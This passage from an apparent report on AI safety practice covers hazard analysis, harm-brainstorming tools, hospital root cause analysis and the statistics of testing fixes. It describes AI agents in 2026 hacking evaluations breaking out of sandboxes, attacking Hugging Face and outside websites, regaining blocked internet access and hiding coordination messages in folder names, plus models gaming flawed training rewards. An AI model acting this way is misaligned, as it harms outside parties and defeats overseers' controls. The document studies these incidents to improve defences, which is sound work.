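The usual reply is to analyse a specific use of a model instead of the model itself. PHASE's developers found "use of the image generator" too vague to be helpful, but making and publishing a particular storyboard was specific enough for them to identify who controlled what. A bank could likewise analyse the use of a chatbot to answer questions about mortgages.

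This works well for the bank but less well for the company that supplies the model, which might have thousands of such customers. The supplier can analyse what all the uses share, such as the process for releasing an update or cutting off a customer who misuses the model, and tell customers what to analyse themselves. Uses that nobody planned will still be missed by both.

### The time it takes

Mylius answers the complaint about slowness with a trial at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. Google judged that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if done at the start. If the engineers spent half their time on it, the trial took five person-months, a small effort if even one of the four incidents was serious. But Google was judging its own trial, and reliability is easier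 to define than most harms that AI causes.

Five months is still a long time for a company that updates its models every few weeks. Mylius suggests starting with the worst losses and reusing the control structure from one version to the next, since an update usually affects only some of the control actions. Reusing the structure seems right for changes to tools or procedures, but it is riskier for a new model, which may behave differently in every part of that structure.

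Language models could do some of this analysis. STPA divides it into many small tasks, and Mylius argues that this makes it easier to delegate and check. With 40 control actions and four ways for each to be unsafe, a model would answer 160 short questions, and a person could trace each answer to a particular arrow in the diagram.

There is little evidence on how well this works, and most of it is old. Qi and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found it too unreliable to use alone, but thought that with careful human involvement it might outperform experts. Mylius cites a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, who recommended treating language models' contributions to safety arguments as experimental until more research validates them. Today's models are much more capable and would presumably do better, but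 a model can only work from the description it gets. If the diagram leaves out the arrow from antibiotic orders to the sepsis score, a fluent list of 160 answers may leave it out too.

Reviewing a hazard analysis may soon take longer than drafting it. If a model produces 500 possible causes and a person needs three minutes to judge each one, the review takes 25 hours, about twice as long as Rismani and colleagues needed to analyse one whole stage by hand. A team could have the model group similar causes, then start its review with those linked to the worst losses. People who know the hospital or company should draw the control structure themselves, because they know whether anyone reads the alerts.

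## Using past failures to help people imagine new ones

Hazard analysis only works if somebody thinks of the hazard, and people who build technology tend to think of a few harms in areas they already know. In *BLIP*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) asked nine computer science researchers who worked on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality to list undesirable consequences of their technology. They had 15 minutes but ran out of ideas after seven and a half minutes on average, with about six consequences each. One researcher, who had written more than five papers on social media and mental health, listed harms to mental health and then found more of the same kind by searching online.

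Indifference only partly explains why researchers and developers fail to consider harms. Pang and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 20 computer science researchers, who were eager to consider bad consequences but had no good process for doing so. None of them was actively using the tools that already existed. Other people don't see considering harms as their job. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) spoke to ten Google employees who build AI prototypes. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) proposes using memorable stories to reach such developers.

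### What developers write down

A **model card** is a document that developers publish with a model to describe its uses and limits. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) draws on 461,181 model cards collected from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022, and most of those sections contained only the unfilled template. Removing copies and near-copies left 2,863 distinct risks.

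They then compared the risks in model cards with 967 risks from published research and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, using the same seven categories. Bias, toxic content and technical failures made up 81% of the risks developers mentioned but 51% of the incidents. The other five categories show where the lists differ:

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
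| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The gap for malicious use is plausible. One developer correctly warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", but a reader has to imagine a fraudster to see why that matters.

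These percentages are a poor measure of foresight, though. The developers' column counts copied text every time it appears, so a few original cards strongly affect its percentages. A developer who lists ten kinds of bias and one kind of fraud also isn't predicting that bias will be ten times as common. And the incidents come mostly from news reports, which rarely cover slow harms to jobs or the environment, so researchers may be right to give these harms more attention than the incident counts suggest. The unfilled templates are stronger evidence of neglect than the differences in the table.

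*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) extends the comparison to companies' risk disclosures, labeling each passage with the same set of labels used for 1,901 incidents. Companies should be easier to judge than the developers of general models because they know what their products are for.

### Imagining that the project has already failed

A **pre-mortem** is an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in 2007. The usual procedure is:

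1. Everyone learns the plan in detail.
2. The leader announces that some time has passed and the project has failed badly.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of.
4. People take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete.
5. The project's manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

For an AI product, the leader should describe a failure that harmed somebody, such as "It is next March, and our chatbot has cost thousands of customers their refunds." Otherwise, the team may write mostly about late launches and weak sales. The exercise also makes criticism part of the job. The testers who thought OpenAI's April 2025 model felt slightly off might have found it easier to say why if someone had asked them to imagine that the launch had already gone wrong.

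Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published experiments on this kind of "prospective hindsight" in 1989. They varied whether an event was in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or uncertain, then examined the explanations people gave for it. The experiments did not measure whether those explanations were correct, though advocates often cite them as evidence that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

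Moving the event in time made little difference, but when people treated it as certain, their explanations were longer and included a higher share of specific episodes. That is a good reason to say the project "has failed" instead of "might fail", though it doesn't show that the reasons people give are right.

In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a pre-mortem, while others critiqued the plan, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or did no exercise. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. This is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment did not establish how good the plan was. Klein also had a stake in the result. Neither study involved AI.

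### Showing people what went wrong before

A pre-mortem draws only on what the team already knows. Several research groups have built tools that add outside material, either records of past harms or hypothetical harms generated by a language model.

BLIP, the tool that Pang and colleagues built, takes articles from technology magazines and uses a language model to find and summarise the bad consequences they describe. It sorts these into ten areas of life, such as health, politics and equality. The nine researchers first listed consequences from memory, then searched online, then used BLIP, always in that order:

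| Stage | New consequences | Areas of life covered | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.11 | 4.11 | 7.5 |
| Online search | 3.88 | 2.78 | 8.2 |
| BLIP | 7.00 | 5.00 | 10.5 |

Participants used BLIP last, after they had already listed the obvious consequences, so finding new ones was probably hardest at that stage. They still found about 0.67 new consequences a minute with it, compared with 0.47 by searching. But they could take a consequence straight from the screen, so the difference is partly because a tidy list is quicker to read than a page of search results.

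In a second study, six doctoral students used BLIP on their own projects and each bookmarked about eight relevant articles in 13 minutes. Only three said they would use it for future projects. A student building heart monitors learned "a lot" about social impact but wasn't sure it was their responsibility to think about it.

Wang and colleagues developed Farsight, a tool that appears beside the window where someone is writing a prompt. It shows news stories about incidents whose wording is similar to the prompt's. A language model also suggests who might use the product, who else it might affect and how each group could be harmed. The prompt writer can edit these suggestions or ask for more.

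The Farsight trial is more convincing than the BLIP trial because it tested people after they had stopped using the tool. Forty-two Google employees first listed the possible harms of an email summariser. They then practised on a different product with Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide, with 14 people in each group. Finally, without help, they listed the possible harms of an article summariser. On average, the Farsight group named 2.42 more harms than they had at the start, the group with the simpler version named 3.00 more, and the group with the written guide named 0.14 fewer.

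Before using Farsight, most people began by asking how the summariser could fail, as in a failure mode and effects analysis. Afterwards, more of them began by asking who would use it and what for. The past incidents may have contributed little to this change. Participants rated the incident panel lower than Farsight's other features, and some found the articles irrelevant or too slow to read. Both versions of Farsight included the panel, so the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the generated suggestions.

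AHA!, an earlier tool, starts with a grid in which each row is a person or group and each column is a way the system could go wrong, such as wrongly rejecting a qualified job applicant. For each cell, it generates a short story that asks the reader to imagine being that person and to complete the story with a harm. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) had 98 online workers and the language model GPT-3 complete these stories for five products. Their answers described 4,113 harms. The workers' answers covered different types of harm from the model's, and the two sets together covered more than either did alone.

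Nine professionals who reviewed AHA!'s results found harms they believed they would have missed. They also warned that the tool replaces thinking up harms with reviewing them. The reviewing could be slow, since AHA! listed more than 800 possible harms per product.

RiskRAG (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) drafts the risk section of a model card. It finds cards for similar models and incidents involving similar systems, then has a language model adapt their risks to the new model and to four likely uses. The researchers compared its output with the cards of 215 popular models. It recovered about 75% of the risks the developers had listed, but only about 20% of its suggestions matched one of those risks. Many of the others were probably valid risks that the developers had left out, judging by ten cards the researchers checked by hand.

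In a trial with 50 developers, 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to an ordinary model card. In a second trial, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals used the reports to choose between two models. They gave better arguments for their choice and decided more cautiously, though more caution doesn't always mean a better choice.

### Newer tools

These early tools used language models far weaker than today's best, so complaints about generic or far-fetched suggestions are probably out of date. Newer tools also try to give more specific suggestions. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes an assistant that joins a team's online whiteboard as a participant and can look up related incidents. Its instructions list "creates bias in the system" as too vague and give "misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good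 example, a problem a team could test for the same day.

The newest tool, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), addresses the complaint that past incidents are often irrelevant. It describes 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products using the same set of features, including the technology, the setting and the intended users. For a new product, it ranks incidents by how many features match and how similar the descriptions are. For a digital wallet, for instance, it suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot could see other people's private conversations, whereas a search by wording alone suggested a dispute about the training data for an image generator.

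A language model judged RiskLens's suggestion more relevant in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. But the same model had labelled the examples used to train the ranking, so RiskLens was in effect trained to match the judge's ratings. A human rater agreed with the judge on 86% of a sample of 50, which makes this less worrying.

Twenty-one people then used RiskLens to revise a risk assessment, and on average they rated the new version higher on all 11 measures, from clarity to rigour. The study had no control group, and people who spend longer on a plan usually think it has improved. One participant said that the sources made a judgement "feel more defensible", but that doesn't show the judgement was correct.

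### More harms, or the right ones?

Nearly all these studies count ideas or ask for opinions. To measure quality, the Farsight trial had seven people with experience in responsible AI rate how likely and how severe each harm was. It found no significant improvement in either, but the raters barely agreed (kappas of 0.14 and 0.09). Three raters scored the likelihood that a bad summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. With ratings this noisy, the trial could easily have missed a real improvement or decline in quality.

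Classroom studies have a similar problem. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) had students on an AI ethics course explore the AI Incident Database. Afterwards, the students better understood how serious AI harms are and felt more urgency about preventing them, but this doesn't show that they could predict new harms. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), student teams filled in one of three official-style questionnaires about an imaginary video chatbot, and listed a fuller set of issues afterwards. They might also have improved their lists by spending the same time thinking about the chatbot without a questionnaire.

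Comparing methods by the number of ideas they produce can be misleading. Suppose one team lists 10 harms, of which three later happen, and another lists 20, of which four happen. The second team did twice as well by count, but its ten extra entries caught only one more real harm and gave somebody nine more false leads to check. Catching that harm is worth the extra checking if it is a death, but not if it is a misspelt name.

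As with hazard analysis, a fair test of foresight would give teams a product's original launch documents and ask them to list possible harms. Half the teams would also use a tool containing nothing published after the launch. Researchers would then compare each team's list with the harms that people later reported. None of the studies above did this.

### When old cases narrow the view

Examples can also limit the imagination. Jansson and Smith (1991) gave designers a sample solution before they started work, and many copied its features, including some the instructions had ruled out. A team that reads ten cases of biased hiring software may become good at spotting bias in hiring but overlook other kinds of harm.

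Past cases are an especially unreliable guide when the technology is changing quickly. In the incident data that Rao and colleagues used, which ended in January 2025, AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for less than 1% of harms. This category is probably the closest match for the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. A team that ranked risks by how often they had caused harm would have put it near the bottom. RiskRAG has the same bias because it gives higher priority to risks that have already caused harm.

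An easy precaution is to have people write their own list of possible harms before they see any cases, and then use the cases to find gaps. The professionals who tried AHA! disagreed about whether this order was better. It seems safer, since people can't undo the influence of an example they have already seen.

Fiction may help people imagine harms that have no precedent. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, people who had read invented stories about a product spread their answers fairly evenly over 17 types of harm. Among those who had not read the stories, 79.1% of the answers were about privacy and well-being. The even spread may not match the harms that would actually occur, but it suggests that the readers were less fixated on a few types.

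Teams can also invite people the product will affect. One Farsight participant admitted taking "a very American-centric point of view" and not considering that a government might use a toxicity detector to monitor phones. Someone who has lived under such a government might have raised that risk early. The invitation should extend beyond customers, since Li and colleagues found that generative AI often harms people who aren't using it. *ECHO* (2025) proposes a participatory method that accounts for the field in which people will use a system and each participant's role in that field.

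Another remedy is to change one feature of an old case and work out what would happen. This keeps the detail that makes real cases useful but forces people to think about something that hasn't happened yet.

### Turning one incident into questions

In August 2020, after cancelling school exams because of the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to estimate students' grades. Buçinca and colleagues write that 40% of students got lower grades than expected, that poorer students fared worse, and that protests forced the government to withdraw the results. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results, so a strong student at a school with a weak record could get a lower grade regardless of their own work.

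Suppose a lender is planning an AI agent that sets credit limits for new shops, partly from how earlier borrowers in the same neighbourhood repaid their loans. A search for incidents about lending would not find the exam case. But Tang and colleagues suggest asking which circumstances made a past failure possible, whether they are present in the new product, and what would prevent the same outcome. Those questions connect the two cases:

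| What happened in 2020 | Question for the lender | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm judged students partly by their school's record | How much does the neighbourhood change the limit for a shop with healthy accounts? | Give the agent the same accounts with 50 different addresses |
| Poorer students fared worse | Do shops in poorer areas get lower limits than their accounts justify? | Compare shops with similar accounts in richer and poorer areas |
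| Students and families scrambled to appeal before losing university places | Can an owner get a wrong limit corrected before running out of stock? | Submit ten test appeals and time them |
| Universities had to cope with unexpected numbers of students | Who else depends on these limits? | Ask shop owners, suppliers and landlords |

The team can then change one feature. Students all got their grades on the same day, so they could compare them and protest together. The lender will set limits one at a time, and shop owners seldom discuss their credit. The same fault could last for years without a public complaint, so the lender needs to repeat the address test every month instead of waiting for customers to object.

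The team should also look for differences that make the old case less relevant. A shop owner with a low limit can try another lender, while a student had only one set of grades. That would make the harm less serious, unless the other lenders use the same agent. The team can ask its supplier how many do.

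## Choosing corrective actions and measuring whether they reduce harm

During a routine cataract operation at a large hospital, a surgeon implanted the wrong lens. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one of which an assistant had brought in, and that the staff's double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's own responsibility for choosing the lens, ran a training programme, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon there chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

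*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) gives this case as an example of a hospital failing to learn. The diagnosis seems to have been sound, but none of the four measures kept a second lens out of the room, so avoiding another mix-up still depended on someone telling the lenses apart.

### From posters to physical barriers

Safety engineers rank corrective actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs drew up such a ranking for hospitals in 2001, adapting one that other industries had long used to protect workers. The ranking now appears in the 2015 guidance *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement publishes.

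| Strength | Kinds of action | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Remind staff to check drip sites every two hours |
| Intermediate | Checklists, extra staff, software changes, fewer distractions | Give nurses a quiet room for programming drug pumps |
| Stronger | Physical changes, simpler processes, devices that prevent the error | Use tubing that fits only the correct connector |

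IHI accepts that hospitals often need the weaker actions, such as teaching staff what a new procedure requires. But it advises every review team to find at least one intermediate or stronger action as well.

The ranking comes from long practice in safety engineering, but some of the placings are debatable. For example, visible involvement by senior managers counts as a stronger action, even though managers can forget things too. Having a second person review a dose calculation is a weaker action, while having two nurses calculate the dose independently is an intermediate one. This distinction makes sense because a nurse who has already seen a colleague's answer may well accept the same mistake.

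Each action should also have a completion date, a measure of success and one named person with the authority to carry it out. IHI advises against assigning an action to a committee, because nobody on it is clearly responsible. If senior managers reject an action, they should explain why, so that the team can propose another. Hospitals need rules like these because many recommended actions are never carried out. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that only 45% to 70% are.

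### Where the fixes for AI belong

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set out the company's response five weeks after it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced their own changes in August. The table gives one example of each of five common types of fix, with its likely strength under the hospital ranking.

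| Type of fix | Example | Strength in a hospital | What differs for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" | Weaker | The model gets the instruction in every run, but may disregard it |
| Retraining | OpenAI rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken | Weaker | It changes every copy of the model, but may not carry over to new situations |
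| New pre-release test | Anthropic added a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution | Weaker, or intermediate if failure blocks the release | The model may recognise the test |
| Human check | OpenAI has automated alerts page researchers and security engineers | Weaker or intermediate | Agents can act faster than people can respond |
| Restriction on access | AISI is adding detailed network controls to its exercises | Stronger | The agent may look for a way round |

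Reminders work poorly in hospitals partly because people forget them. A model receives its instructions again in every run, so a few sentences can have a large effect. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during a hacking exercise. ChatGPT's normal system prompt and scaffolding could reduce the rate of these attacks more than a hundredfold, though OpenAI did not report how much of the reduction came from the prompt alone. In the UK institute's replays, an explicit order not to attack stopped most attacks but not all. An instruction is therefore well worth adding, but a company shouldn't rely on it alone to prevent severe harm.

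IHI ranks training low as a corrective action because staff leave and people forget even high-profile incidents. Neither problem affects a model whose weights stay fixed after training. But replacing the model is like replacing the whole staff on the same day, so the company has to check that the new model has learned the same behavior.

Human checks depend heavily on what people are supposed to do when they are unsure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, so it continued. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert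 is false.

Restricting access is the strongest type of fix in the table, but the hospital ranking was designed for hazards such as misconnected tubing, which can't look for a way around a fix as OpenAI's agents did. In early July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, an internal service that let them install software packages. OpenAI's security team blocked one route the agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The rebuilt service was running by 8 July. That same day, agents regained internet access by another route and set up a new message board, writing messages in folder names.

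A company should therefore judge a barrier by how well it holds when a capable model tries to get past it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model try to escape its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, before an evaluation. The attempt takes place under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

A company can sometimes remove the hazard. OpenAI deactivated the experimental model behind most of the attack and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). Companies could also remove impossible tasks from evaluations. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

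Dropping the unsolved tasks would probably help less than one would expect from the 93% figure, because agents could get stuck on the next-hardest tasks instead. The hardest tasks also reveal the most about what a new model can do. As a compromise, Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution.

Fixes can also create new risks, which Peerally and colleagues call risk migration. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect escape attempts and block them before they happen. It had to modify the version it used in training to avoid encouraging the model to evade the monitoring. Stronger actions also tend to have larger downsides. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter controls would slow its research.

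### How many clean uses are enough?

IHI distinguishes between a **process measure**, which shows whether people carried out the action, and an **outcome measure**, which shows whether the action worked. For a new system that encourages staff to use hand gel, the process measure might be compliance across 100 patient encounters observed over a week, with 95% expected. The outcome measure might be a 20% reduction in infections that patients catch from staff.

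OpenAI's repair of Artifactory shows why both are necessary. The company had rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' login details and tightened access, so a process measure would have shown success, but the agents were back on the internet the same day.

The simplest outcome measure is whether the harm happens again. Suppose a fault has the same probability p in each use, and uses are independent. If n uses pass without a fault and n is large, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. The chance of n uses without a fault is (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

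If a fault used to occur once in 1,000 uses, a company needs about 3,000 uses without the fault to be reasonably confident that the rate has fallen at all. Showing that it has fallen to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the fault recurs once in n uses, the upper bound on its rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

This calculation treats the old rate as known, but often it isn't. A single failure in 1,000 uses is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Suppose the company then makes a useless change and sees no failures in the next 3,000 uses. That is weak evidence that the change worked, because if exactly one failure occurs in 4,000 uses, it has a 25% chance of falling in the first 1,000 even if the change did nothing.

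The number of clean runs needed to show an improvement varies widely between the incidents of 2026. Anthropic first found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so it would need about 70,000 clean runs. Four of those six runs involved attacks on the same company in the same exercise. If Anthropic counted those four as one incident, it would need about 141,000. In AISI's exercise, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, so about 37 clean runs under the same conditions would be enough.

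Replays can provide evidence sooner. If a model misbehaves in 80% of replays from a certain point in a transcript, 20 replays without misbehavior after a fix indicate that the new rate is below about 15%, though only for that point.

A company with many users can learn more by giving the fix to a random half of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 in 1,000 uses to 1 in 2,000, it would need about 47,000 uses in each group. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would reach that in less than three hours, although checking the conversations would take longer. If the harm is severe, leaving half the users without the fix would be hard to justify, but the company could still compare two plausible fixes.

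### When the model or its users change

The rule of three works only if future uses resemble the clean uses already recorded. After a company replaces a model, the old model's 3,000 clean uses are weak evidence about the new one. A company that updates its model every month may never collect enough clean uses of any version to learn much about a rare fault. It can rerun a fixed set of difficult cases on each new version, but newer models may recognise those cases or have seen them in training.

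The overall rate of harm can also fall because people use the system differently, even if the system is no safer. Suppose a chatbot answers 1 in 100 legal questions harmfully and all other questions safely. If 10% of its questions are legal, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. The company adds a warning that doesn't improve the answers but drives away most of the lawyers who use the chatbot, so only 2% of questions are now legal. The overall rate falls to 1 in 5,000. In 3,000 uses, only about 60 questions will be legal, and there is about a 55% chance that the chatbot answers all of them safely (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55).

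The company should therefore count only uses that could trigger the fault. It would need about 300 legal questions answered without the fault, however many other questions people ask. Runs in which an agent solves its task in five minutes are similarly weak evidence that a fix keeps agents off the internet, because such an agent has little reason to look for another way to solve the task.

Undetected failures also make a fix look better than it is. If reviewers detect 60% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean uses provide only as much evidence as 1,800 would with perfect detection, and the company needs 5,000 to reach the same bound. A new monitor may have the opposite effect, raising the number of recorded failures while the true number falls, so the company should apply the same monitor to old and new transcripts before comparing them.

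### The evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have used root cause analysis widely since the late 1990s, but there is little evidence that it has made patients safer. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 analyses that one large American teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 of them proposed any solutions. Among the 499 solutions in the paper's results, the most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). Changes to the physical environment made up 4.8%.

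In one case, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was effective as written and that human error was a factor. They recommended re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings.

Over the eight years, the hospital analysed 25 cases of objects left inside patients, but such cases kept occurring. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality and type of the solutions. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison hospital, so we can't tell how many cases there would have been without the analyses.

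With figures like these, a hospital could easily conclude that a useless fix had worked. Twenty-five cases in eight years is about three a year. Even if the underlying rate never changed, a year with six cases would be unsurprising, and the next year would probably be better whatever the hospital did. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects any before-and-after comparison that starts with an unusually bad period, which is when organisations tend to investigate.

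A larger study found a similar mix of recommendations. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, examined all 227 analyses of the most serious incidents in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. An expert graded each of the 1,137 recommendations studied using the Veterans Affairs criteria, and rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. The grades measure the kind of action recommended, not whether it reduced harm to patients.

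Few studies measure harm directly. In 2008, Percarpio, Watts and Weeks reviewed the literature and found few studies that had measured clinical outcomes. Later reviews have found much the same. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety*, a systematic review covering research up to December 2018, included 21 studies. The reviewers concluded, according to TapRooT's *Why Does Healthcare Root Cause Analysis Fail?*, that root cause analysis is useful for identifying causes but not for implementing measures that prevent recurrence. TapRooT sells a rival method and so has an interest in repeating this conclusion, but the conclusion is the reviewers' own.

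*Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reviewed ten studies of root cause analysis at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had devised the action ranking. All ten were retrospective, and researchers looking back at a change usually can't rule out regression to the mean or the effects of other improvements made at the same time. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of how hospitals choose their recommendations, found no consensus on how to judge whether a recommendation is effective.

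Hospitals seem to have mostly tested a poor version of root cause analysis. Local staff with little training often investigate under a deadline and then recommend reminders. Peerally and colleagues still consider it promising, and want professional investigators and more analysis across many incidents. But a method that works only when experts use it will do less good in practice, and AI companies have few experienced investigators.

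### Debriefs, rockets and airliners

The strongest experimental evidence comes from after-action reviews, in which people discuss how a task they just finished went and how to do it better. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples and 2,136 people, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an average improvement of 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who had a review did better than about 75% of those who did not. Keiser and Arthur's 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies found a slightly larger average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations.

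These reviews usually concern tasks that people repeat soon afterwards, so participants can quickly see whether a change helped. Rare harms don't provide that feedback. The results are a good reason for an AI company to rehearse its response to an alert and discuss each rehearsal, but they are little evidence of whether investigating one break-in prevents the next.

Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failures lasted longer. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) found that American airlines learned more from accidents and incidents with varied causes than from those with similar ones, perhaps because simple explanations make it easy to blame somebody and move on. Neither study was an experiment, and rocket failures are easier to spot than a chatbot's mistakes, which can go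 unnoticed for months.

The MIT researcher Arnold Barnett and colleagues estimated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, roughly a fortyfold improvement. Accident investigations can't explain all of it, because engines, navigation, weather forecasting and pilot training also improved over the same period.

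It is easier to credit them with particular changes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

After the crash, US regulators required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Such crashes then became much rarer among American airlines. The device already existed, so the investigation probably helped mainly by persuading regulators to require it. In 1976, NASA set up a confidential reporting system that could pass on warnings like United's.

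### What AI companies can show so far

There are no studies of AI yet comparable to the hospital studies, and most of the evidence comes from companies testing their own fixes. The Epic sepsis alert offers one of the better comparisons because researchers tested its old and new versions on the same patients. The new version was more accurate, but that doesn't show that it saved lives. Epic might also have improved the model even without outside criticism of the first version.

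Companies can also test whether a new monitor would have caught an old incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. The safeguards on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

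These are useful checks, but a company that already knows what an incident looked like can tune a monitor to find it. OpenAI improved its monitor in this way while investigating, so its estimate may overstate how well the monitor would catch unfamiliar attacks. A harder test would be to freeze the monitor and try it on the next incident at another company.

The effect of prevention during training is harder to measure. In April 2026, before Anthropic knew about any of its incidents, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to improve their quality. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them. The company suspects this work prevented worse incidents.

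To test that idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. The model attacked simulated systems, which shows that training concentrated on flawed environments can cause harm. The experiment doesn't measure how much harm the April clean-up prevented, because flawed environments were a small part of the normal training mixture.

Anthropic acknowledged the limits of its testing before release, writing that its tests now cover these incidents but "did not anticipate them". It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. It had already seen some of the underlying behaviour, however, when Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation and an earlier model searched for users' login details without permission. Its tests had revealed these tendencies but not how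 severe the consequences could be.

Adding the missing exercise to the tests is sensible, but Anthropic expects other gaps to remain. A company could estimate how serious those gaps are by listing every significant failure found after release and recording whether any test had pointed to it. If the share of failures that the tests missed did not fall over several releases, the company was probably only adding tests for the last incident.

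### Did the lessons of summer 2026 spread?

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI happened within weeks of one another, so they provide a small test of whether organisations learn from each other. The dates below come from the three organisations' own accounts, including OpenAI (2026), which covers the tests that outside partners ran.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
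| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident over the Artifactory crash |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack on its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its own transcripts and stops its hacking evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents |
| 25 July | AISI starts its evaluation, with open internet access |
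| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular, which built the tests |
| 28 July | AISI detects and contains its incident |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models also broke into a real website |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 3 August | AISI notifies OpenAI |
| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish their accounts |

Anthropic's search is the clearest success. Within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had found break-ins dating back as far as April. OpenAI's report led Anthropic to check its own assumptions even though it described a different fault. OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's had used an open connection.

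AISI started its evaluation four days after the same disclosure, so it had little time to read a preliminary report and change its procedures. It had also opened its internet connection deliberately, so checking for the fault that OpenAI described would not have helped. But the broader lesson still applied, that an agent stuck on a hacking exercise may attack outsiders. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and admits that it did not reconsider open access quickly enough as models became more capable.

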